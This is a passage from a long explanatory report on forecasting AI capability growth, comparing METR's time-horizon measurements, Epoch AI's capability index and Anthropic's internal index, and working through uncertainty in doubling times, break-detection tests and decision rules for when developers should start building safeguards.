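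The slope of the line is more reliable than any single horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too high and the whole line moves up, but its slope barely changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

Errors that affect only short or only long tasks are more serious. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. The difference was probably partly because the benchmark's annotators had underestimated how long the easiest fixes would take. This made the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend line too steep.

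### Time Horizon 1.1 and the faster trend

By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People have been timed on only five of those 31. The other times are estimates, so the top of the scale could have the kind of error that distorted the SWE-bench result.

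METR measured 14 models again on the new tasks. Its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the line became steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in a year at the new rate | Time to go from 8 to 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
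| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 13 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | Just under 9 months |

(The first row hardly changed because METR kept its original estimates for the models from before 2023.)

The choice of starting year makes more difference here than the new tasks do. The developer in the earlier example, with its 8-hour model and nine months of security work ahead, has ten months to spare on the longest trend but is already slightly late on the shortest.

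A trend fitted over a longer period uses more models but includes earlier progress that may have been slower for reasons that no longer apply. A trend fitted over a shorter period is more current but uses few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven models for 2024 and 2025, so they had little confidence in that trend.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested which type of curve best predicts the performance of later models. It fitted eight types to the early part of each data series and checked them against the models that came next, mainly over the following six months. The data series were METR's time horizon, the ECI and two other indexes, one of mathematics tests and one of unusual machine learning problems.

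On every measure except the last, a single straight line from 2023 onward fit worse than two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves also fit well, so the exact rate remains uncertain. Still, developers have good reason to stop using the seven-month doubling time for near-term planning, at least for programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI found the speed-up.

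METR had to extend its tasks again during 2026. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assessed public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that need judgement.

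*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the latest published doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days). At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. This doubling time is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January, but the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed, because METR changed the tasks in between. The January revision had already shown that new tasks alone can change the slope.

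### How the ECI compares models that took different tests

The ECI needs no human times. It relies on a simple observation: a model is probably strong if it scores well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark is probably hard if strong models score badly on it. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, turned this into a joint statistical model that estimates both things at once:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

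$C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. A model scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope $\alpha_b$ describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test. For example, suppose model A takes an easy benchmark, model C takes a hard one, and model B takes both. The easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

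- A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 0.
- B scores 88% on the easy benchmark. Since $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, its ability is 2.
- B scores only 27% on the hard benchmark. Since $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, that benchmark is one unit harder than B is able, which puts its difficulty at 3.
- C scores 73% on the hard benchmark. Since $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, its ability is 4.

C is therefore four units ahead of A. The formula also predicts the missing results, about 98% for C on the easy benchmark and about 5% for A on the hard one. A researcher would have learned very little from those scores, because one is close to the maximum and the other is close to zero. A and C can be compared only because B took both tests, which connects the two halves of the data.

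The real data have many such links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs, and computed the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted them all. The index had 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, and Epoch AI added seven more in July, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI now estimates a range of plausible values for each model as well as a single score. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range in which scores are informative about ability.

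The fit uses no release dates or data on computing power. When Ho and colleagues plotted the ability of the leading models against time, they still got roughly a straight line, rising by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### Why ECI points have no natural unit

Ability and difficulty enter the formula only as a difference, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten doesn't change them either. The data therefore cannot determine where zero is or how large a unit should be, so the researchers have to choose both.

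Ho and colleagues set the zero point of their scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense language questions, and set that benchmark's slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is therefore one twentieth of the gap between those two scores. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean that it is 15% more capable.

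One ECI point has a definite effect on a model's expected score on any one benchmark, but the effect differs between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. When a model's ECI increases from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

As Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains, the scale also reflects how hard a task is for language models relative to other tasks, not how hard it is for people. A task that any office worker can do counts as very difficult if models fail at it.

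One way to give the points a practical meaning is to convert them into time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their original scale predicts METR's horizons fairly well ($R^2 = 0.85$, where 1 would be a perfect fit):

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

The first GPT-4, with an ability of 1.60, has an estimated time horizon of 3.8 minutes, and GPT-5, with an ability of 2.65, has one of 181 minutes. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 gives 3.5 and 214 minutes. The yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. It is somewhat reassuring that two such different methods give similar rates, but many of the benchmarks in the index test programming and mathematics, so both methods miss some of the same abilities.

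### Anthropic's internal version

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the AECI, in the system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI uses Epoch AI's formula with different data, combining about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

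The internal benchmarks give Anthropic more evidence about its own models, including unreleased ones. They also make the result hard to check. Outsiders can repeat the method with public scores, but they will get different numbers. Anthropic published its values only as a plot, so AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values that a statistician read off it.

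Anthropic built the AECI to detect changes of pace. It takes the best-scoring configuration of each model, keeps only the models that improved on all its earlier ones, and chooses a breakpoint in the series. It then fits one straight line before the breakpoint and another after it, and divides the slopes:

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points per year after the break}}{\text{points per year before it}}$$

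If an index rose by 12 points a year before the break and 24 after it, the ratio of the slopes is 2. With units ten times smaller, the slopes would be 120 and 240, and the ratio would still be 2. The test therefore works even though the index has no natural unit. But comparing the slopes means assuming that ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points near the bottom, which depends on the S-shaped curve being right.

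The choice of breakpoint also affects the result, because a developer's own leading models provide few data points. When Anthropic repeated the calculation with three different breakpoints, the ratio for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

### Which measure suits which decision

A time horizon is better than an ECI score for decisions that depend on a particular level of ability. A company board or a minister can picture a week's work by a skilled programmer, and a developer can write a task length into a threshold, as Anthropic did with its checkpoint for tasks of two to eight hours. An ECI of 160 would mean little to a board or a minister until someone explained which tests a model at that level passes.

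However, equal proportional increases in the time horizon are not equally difficult for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

An index is better than a horizon for deciding whether progress has sped up. A horizon can also show this, but its slope depends on one collection of tasks, and METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth when it revised that collection. An index uses dozens or hundreds of tests, and researchers can add harder ones as models master the existing ones. The result still depends on the choice of tests, which Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty about the AECI. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by removing groups of benchmarks and refitting the index, as Anthropic did, to see whether the change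 in slope remains.

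## Estimating how uncertain a forecast is

Extending a trend line gives a single date, which can be wrong for four reasons. The model's score may be noisy, the testers may have picked unusual tasks, the statistician may have chosen an unsuitable curve, or the trend itself may change. METR's error bars for a model's time horizon cover only the noise and the choice of tasks, although a change in the trend can move the date furthest.

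A decision-maker needs the probability that a model will cross the threshold before the safeguards are ready, and the assumptions behind it. Developers rarely publish this probability. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) says that rigorous methods for making and validating these forecasts are urgently needed because people already base policy and career choices on them.

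### From one score to a range of dates

If the current horizon is $h$, the threshold is $H$ and the doubling time is $D$, the time left is

$$T = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{h}\right).$$

In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours. Reaching a work-month of 167 hours would take $\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$ more doublings. That is about 24 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 12 months if it doubles every 105 days.

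But METR's 95% interval for the model ran from 8.5 to 55 hours:

| True horizon of the model | Doublings left | Time left at 105 days per doubling | Time left at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 5.5 months | 11 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 15 months | 30 months |

Even someone who is sure of the faster pace has to plan for anything from about 5 to 15 months.

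If the true horizon is half the estimate, models will reach the threshold one doubling time later than forecast, however far away it is. If the true doubling time is twice the estimate, the whole wait doubles. The two delays are equal when the threshold is one doubling away. For a distant threshold, an error in the doubling time matters much more, so better tests of the current model won't narrow the range of forecast dates by much.

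METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours, and the example also goes far beyond that. It assumes that the trend continues through a range where nobody has yet measured a model this way.

### Noise in the score and the choice of tasks

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It draws groups of similar tasks at random from its collection, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each group and attempts within each task. It estimates the horizon from the resulting dataset and repeats the process many times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the results.

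Very little of the uncertainty comes from luck on individual attempts. According to Nguyen and Fithian, if attempts at the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. A model that fails a task once will usually fail it again, so repeating the same tasks adds little information, and adding new tasks would help much more.

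The testing software also makes some difference. When METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old and new software, the estimated horizons differed by 5% to 35%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 with the new software, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Some of those changes are due to chance, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

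The choice of tasks matters most, particularly for the strongest models. They pass nearly all the short tasks, so their horizons depend on the small number of long ones. When METR removed the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 nearly always solved four that the previous version usually failed or solved only half the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were legitimate.

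Adding long tasks narrows the intervals around horizon estimates. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on METR's original tasks and 2.3 times on the larger set from January 2026. The interval on the larger set was still wide, from 170 to 729 minutes.

Critics complain that intervals this wide cannot separate models that clearly differ. For example, the interval for OpenAI's o3 is 74 to 201 minutes, which overlaps with the interval for Opus 4.5, a model released seven months later with an estimate 2.6 times higher. METR (2026) accepts part of this complaint. Thomas Kwa, who leads much of the time horizon work, wrote that he had no idea whether one Claude model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also pointed out that much of the error is common to all models, so comparing two models is somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest.

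This helps with ranking models and measuring the rate of progress, but not with predicting when models will cross a threshold. The threshold is a fixed number of hours, so an error that makes every model look twice as capable still makes the forecast date one doubling time earlier.

### METR's note on modelling assumptions

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations and published a note by the statistician Alexander Barry on how much its other modelling choices mattered. The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty that discourages a statistical model from fitting extreme values. METR's software penalised steep curves, so the fitted success rate of every AI model fell too gradually as tasks got longer. For strong models, this raised the estimated 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons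 by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

A related problem is that the basic S-shaped curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even those. Fitting these failures flattens the whole curve. Barry tested the effect by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

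Barry tried about a dozen other ways of estimating success rates, including simple rolling averages and curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He then removed one group of similar tasks at a time, refitted each curve and checked how well it predicted the results on the removed tasks. A simpler version of METR's curve, in which every model has the same slope, was the most accurate, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information.

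Barry was least sure about errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. He estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. This makes the strongest models' estimated horizons too long.

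To estimate how much noise in the human times affects the horizons, Barry added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes using only the private tasks. He put little weight on the exact numbers, because the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A simpler check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

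Using the crossing-date formula, it is possible to convert these errors into time:

| Source of error | Effect on a recent model's 50% horizon | Shift in the crossing date at 105 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tasks, as in METR's usual interval | Half to double | 3.5 months earlier or later |
| Correcting the regularisation | Up to 20% lower | Up to 1 month later |
| Other success curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2 months later |
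| Removing public tasks (Opus 4.6 only) | 40% lower | 2.5 months later |
| Noise in human times | About 30% lower, perhaps 0 to 60% | About 2 months later, perhaps 0 to 4.5 |
| Doubling time of seven months instead of 105 days | None | 12 months later |

Some of the corrections overlap, so their shifts should not be added together. Most of them lower the estimated capability of recent models and therefore delay the forecast crossing. Considering these errors alone, a developer that relies on METR's standard estimate is more likely to start too early than too late. If the doubling time stays the same, the correction that attracted attention in March changes the date by at most a month. The doubling time affects the date far more, but Barry's note does not address it.

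### When the trend changes

METR estimates that the time horizon of AI models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. At those rates, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to one work-month in 12 to 18 months. Growth would take 10 months on METR's trend since 2024 and 22 months on its trend since 2019. Both figures fall outside the 12-to-18-month range because that range depends on the doubling time having been constant since 2023 and staying constant.

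*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says the main limitation of extrapolation is that it assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. To predict those, a forecaster needs reasons from outside the data. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), and that this share cannot keep growing at the same rate. METR's November finding about Anthropic's pace points the other way, at least for that company. January's interval included neither possibility.

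The review suggests comparing several independent trends and being more confident when they agree. This is sensible, but independent trends are hard to find. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined the public evidence on 62 AI systems and found that 52 of 71 measurements came from METR's time horizon programme. The evidence was as concentrated as if it had come from fewer than two equally large sources. Costa selected the systems for a particular analysis, so the figures don't describe all AI testing. Still, a board shown five charts that all point to 2027 should find out how many of them rely on the same tasks.

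### Testing rival curves on later models

Any flexible enough curve can fit the past, so the useful test is how well it predicts AI models left out of the fit. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves is the most thorough so far. For METR's horizons, Epoch AI started with models released up to January 2024, then added later models one at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again each time. Before running the comparison, it chose the errors over the following six months as its main measure, so it could not pick the period with the most striking result.

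Epoch AI then checked whether the best-performing curve had come out ahead by chance. It removed one data point at a time and counted another curve as a plausible alternative if it performed better in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves met this threshold, so Epoch AI gave no exact rate for the speed-up. It also prepared the data in four ways, including one that used every major release instead of only record-breaking ones, and reached the same general conclusions.

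The best overall fit uses separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, but it benefits from hindsight. OpenAI released the first major reasoning model in September 2024, so a forecaster working that summer could have used the correct method and still had no data for the second line. Testing on later data protects against curves that only fit the past, but it can't reveal a change that hasn't begun.

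Ge and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong without such a test. In February 2026, they fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its midpoint in June 2025. Their curve fitted the data better than METR's exponential. They suggested that ordinary language models had reached a plateau and that reasoning had provided a second burst of growth, which would also level off. They stressed that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and that they still considered continued exponential growth plausible.

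An S-curve levels off at twice the height it has at its midpoint. The fitted curve's midpoint fell in mid-2025, when the best horizons were a little under two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of about three and a half hours. METR had already measured Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at almost five hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is 12 hours.

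The error arose partly because Ge and colleagues minimised the fitting error in minutes instead of in doublings, so the few most recent models dominated the fit. Another cause was that they tested the curve only on the data they had used to fit it, because they had so few models. METR has a more general reason for rejecting S-curves. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to trust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but a ceiling may still exist.

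### Modelling tasks and models together

Held-out tests compare curves but don't change AI models' scores. Item-response models, the kind used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, can improve those scores. Nguyen and Fithian applied this approach to METR's data. They used the time a task takes humans to predict its difficulty on average, but allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. They also estimated the relationship between time and difficulty from the data, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

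To test the result, they split the 79 groups of similar tasks into five parts, fitted the model on four and predicted the fifth, repeating this for each part. Their model had a lower error than METR's approach on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. For the strongest models, the new and old curves are nearly the same.

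No current threshold falls between 2 and 30 minutes, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should rise smoothly among tasks longer than a day. Models could get from 16 to 167 hours much faster than 3.4 doublings suggests if difficulty has another flat stretch there, or much more slowly if it rises steeply. METR can only learn which is true by building longer tasks and plotting their difficulty against how long they take humans.

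A Bayesian hierarchical model goes further by estimating abilities, difficulties and the trend together, so that uncertainty about individual tasks carries through to the forecast date. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves this way and found that they explained the existing data equally well but gave very different forecasts. For a horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated programming, constant exponential growth gave a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033. A quadratic curve, in which growth speeds up, gave July 2028 to March 2032.

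Each interval is correct only if its curve is correct. Someone who doesn't know which curve is right should use a range that allows for both, which here is more than five years wide. A forecaster can weight the curves by how well they predicted held-out models. But when several curves predict equally well, the weights depend on judgement, and the forecaster should publish them so that readers can try others.

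Estimates of the 80% horizon are less certain. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length. Barry's alternatives lengthened them by up to a factor of two. These results differ by up to about 20-fold, which is 4.3 doublings, or 15 months at the faster pace. The forecast date for crossing a threshold is therefore much less certain when a safety policy uses an 80% success rate because it sounds more cautious than when it uses 50%.

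### Testing for a break in the trend

A developer can check whether progress has sped up with a Chow test, which compares how well one straight line fits the data with how well separate lines fit before and after a chosen date. If the date is unknown, the developer tries every possible date and keeps the one where separate lines improve the fit most. This search can make even random data appear to contain a break, so the test needs a stricter standard of evidence.

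In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used this test on AI systems' ability to design machine learning experiments. They gave 20 models eight research problems, with a separate AI writing the code, and compared the results with those of human experts. One measure is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. For the leading models, they found a clear break in December 2025 ($p < 0.001$), when the multiplier went from doubling every 14 months to doubling every three months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The interval allows for uncertainty about the date of the break as well as the slope, because they searched for the date again in every resampled dataset.

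On their other measure, the quality of the final result regardless of the computing used, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break ($p = 0.12$). Because both measures came from the same runs, a company that picked its measure after seeing the results could report either a dramatic acceleration or no acceleration.

The choice can change a forecast considerably. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month figure into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress by modeling its causes, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because their tasks are small and easy to score compared with real research.

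A test should also have a known rate of false alarms. Ho and colleagues measured this by simulating AI progress with and without a sudden acceleration, then applying a two-line test to both. When the pace doubled for all models, the test usually detected the change within two or three months. When the pace stayed the same, it falsely indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the noisiest conditions.

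Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled, and suppose the test always detects a real doubling. After an alarm, the probability is

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.38} \approx 40\%.$$

That is a good reason to investigate further, but the company would probably be wrong if it announced an acceleration. Ho and colleagues likewise recommend using their test only to flag possible accelerations. When they ran it on real data up to 2025, they estimated that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, just short of the twofold increase they required for a detection.

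They suggest borrowing better methods from sequential testing, which medical researchers use to check a trial's results as they come in. An ordinary test is designed for one look at the data, so a company that repeats it after every release will eventually get a false alarm. A sequential test sets the standard of evidence for the whole series in advance, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit. It also takes longer to detect a real change, so the company has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

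### Connecting old and new versions of a test

A break in the trend can also appear because the testers changed the test. Costa compared the time horizons of seven models on METR's original tasks and on the January 2026 version. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). If someone joins old scores for early models to new scores for later ones without converting between the scales, part of the apparent acceleration will come from the new tasks.

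Seven models are too few to measure the conversion well. Costa calculated that reliably detecting a 10% difference between the two scales would take about 31 models tested on both, assuming similar noise and a similar range of ability. He recommends that testers choose such a group in advance, including weak and strong models from several developers, and retest it whenever they revise the tasks. Retesting the same models can be difficult. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the older ones.

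A forecast should name the version of the test it refers to, because a threshold of 64 hours on one set of tasks may not represent the same ability as 64 hours on another.

### Registering forecasts in advance

Forecasters can also make their methods easier to judge by publishing a prediction before the result is known. On April 7, 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a 16-hour horizon for Mythos Preview. Donahue had compared general capability scores with METR's horizons for 19 models and based the prediction on the relationship among the 14 reasoning models. A month later, METR also estimated about 16 hours.

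Because Donahue published first, he could not have adjusted his method to match METR's measurement. But METR's interval is so wide that any prediction from 9 to 54 hours would have fit, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A registered forecast is more informative if it includes a range and specifies the test version, the success rate and what result would count as a miss. A series of such forecasts is better still, because others can then check whether the 95% ranges contain the result about 95% of the time.

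Before each major release, developers could record the score they expect and the probability of crossing each threshold, then publish both with the test results. This would take little extra work. If a model scored much higher than predicted, the developer would have an early sign that its trend was out of date.

### Deciding when to act

A very uncertain forecast can still lead to a clear decision, because acting too early and acting too late usually have different costs. Suppose a company must decide today whether to start building a safeguard. If it starts and no model crosses the threshold before a later start would have been soon enough, it has spent one unit of money and effort for nothing. If it waits and a model crosses first, the harm is ten units. With $p$ as the probability that waiting would make the safeguard late, the company should act when

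$$10p > 1 - p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%.$$

The work-month example shows how far this rule can depart from a central estimate. Suppose the safeguard takes nine months to build and the threshold is a 167-hour horizon. The central estimates for reaching that threshold are 12 months at the faster pace and 24 months at the slower one, so a company that plans around either will wait to start building.

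Now include METR's interval. At 105 days per doubling, a model will cross within nine months if the current horizon is really above about 27 hours. Treating the upper half of METR's interval as half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability of that is about 20%. At seven months per doubling, the current horizon would have to be above about 68 hours, which has a probability of about 1%. If the company thinks the two rates are equally likely, the overall probability is

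$$0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 1\% \approx 10\%,$$

which is just above the limit, so it should start now. In fact it should start as long as it gives the faster pace a probability of at least 43%. This is a much easier question to discuss than the exact month in which a model will cross.

Waiting for better data also makes it more likely that the safeguard will be late. If the company delays the decision by a month, the safeguard will be late should a model cross the threshold within ten months, which has a probability of about 16%. The company would have to expect quite decisive evidence during that month to justify the additional risk.

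The result depends heavily on how much worse acting late is assumed to be than acting early for nothing. If it were only three times as bad, the limit would be 25%, and the company should wait even if it were certain of the faster pace. Statistics can't settle that ratio, which depends on how bad the harm would be, who would suffer it, and whether the company could use the safeguard anyway. Cheap preparations, such as designing a security system or hiring the people to build it, have a low limit and can start on weak evidence. An expensive step such as halting training needs a higher probability, unless it would prevent correspondingly greater harm.

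## What a single measure can miss

The example above uses a 167-hour horizon as the danger threshold and gives the probability that a model will reach it by a certain date. But that score may not match what the model can do outside the test. A company that relies on the score could start preparing too late or spend heavily for nothing, even if it calculates the error bars carefully.

Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, has warned that "people are reading too much into the graph", as quoted by Thompson. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, wrote a note in January 2026 on the limitations of the time horizon. He still thinks it is a good way to turn benchmark results into a figure people can understand, and to estimate how fast AI is improving at software and research tasks. But he thought the important results were the long-run slope and the projected date of a one-month horizon, "not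 the exact time horizon of any particular model". A safety policy that sets a threshold at a given task length does depend on a particular model's exact time horizon.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

Software scores all of METR's original tasks automatically, so each needs a clearly defined right answer. The model doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the model changes it. Kwa and colleagues described these differences from real work in their 2025 paper and rated the tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and the writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this should have been the main result.

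That figure describes models from early 2025 or before. Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving about as fast on the messier half of tasks as on the tidier half. If that continues, messiness delays when a model crosses a threshold but doesn't change the growth rate. But even the messier half was fairly tidy. The average task scored about 3 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Their comparison therefore can't show whether progress is equally fast on the kind of work that automated AI research would require.

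### Whose time sets the scale

Witkin's main objection is that the human completion times are too long. The original study used 97 tasks from HCAST, METR's main task collection, and 286 successful human attempts at them, about three per task. METR recruited the engineers mostly through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed, so Witkin thinks most had a financial reason to work slowly. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin thinks the times could be too long by a large factor, because METR's own maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on METR's code.

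Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster, but some of METR's choices make the times too short. For example, METR ignores failed attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Witkin also points out that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and he expects the true intervals to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals widened by only 14%. An error that shifted everyone's times in the same direction would matter more. If it were as large as the typical difference between people, it would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or a little over four months of progress at the latest published doubling time of 3.6 months.

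Defenders of the graph often argue that such an error would shift the whole trend line without changing its slope. Witkin replies that the error probably grows with task length. An expert can't finish a one-minute task much faster than that, but might finish an "eight-hour" task in one hour.

Suppose horizons have grown from one minute to 16 hours, which is almost ten doublings, with one every four months. If experts need just as long for the one-minute tasks but only four hours for the 16-hour ones, there were really about eight doublings, and each took five months. If experts are 18 times faster on the longest tasks, each doubling took about seven months. The trend is slower in both cases but still clearly exponential, so Witkin goes too far when he says that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the data.

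The same error in human task times matters much more for claims about a recent acceleration than for the long-run trend, because a short period contains few doublings. Growth from one hour to five hours is only 2.3 doublings. If the five-hour tasks actually take two and a half hours, there were 1.3 doublings, and a four-month doubling time becomes seven months. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this concern about 2025, because most of METR's longer tasks had no measured human times. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error in the opposite direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the long tasks look too short and the true trend is steeper than the measured one.

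### Large differences between kinds of work

METR found in July 2025 that horizons were similar on software and mathematics benchmarks but 40 to 100 times shorter on benchmarks of visual computer use, in which a model works from images of the screen. The gap arose partly because models perceived the images poorly. If all these horizons double every 3.6 months, computer use is 19 to 24 months behind. Physical work can be further behind. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

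Task length is sometimes a poor guide to difficulty, even within programming. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, and found that a job's price did not correlate with how often models succeeded at it. Price should roughly reflect the hours of work involved, and Kwa doesn't know why it didn't correlate with success.

Growth rates were more alike. In most of the areas METR compared, horizons doubled every two to six months, though the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double. A reader commenting on Witkin's article in Transformer cited the comparison as evidence that exponential growth is not limited to software engineering. Witkin answered that the other benchmarks have many of the same flaws, since annotators often guessed how long the tasks take humans, the tasks are also artificial, and AI developers train their models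 to do well on all of the benchmarks.

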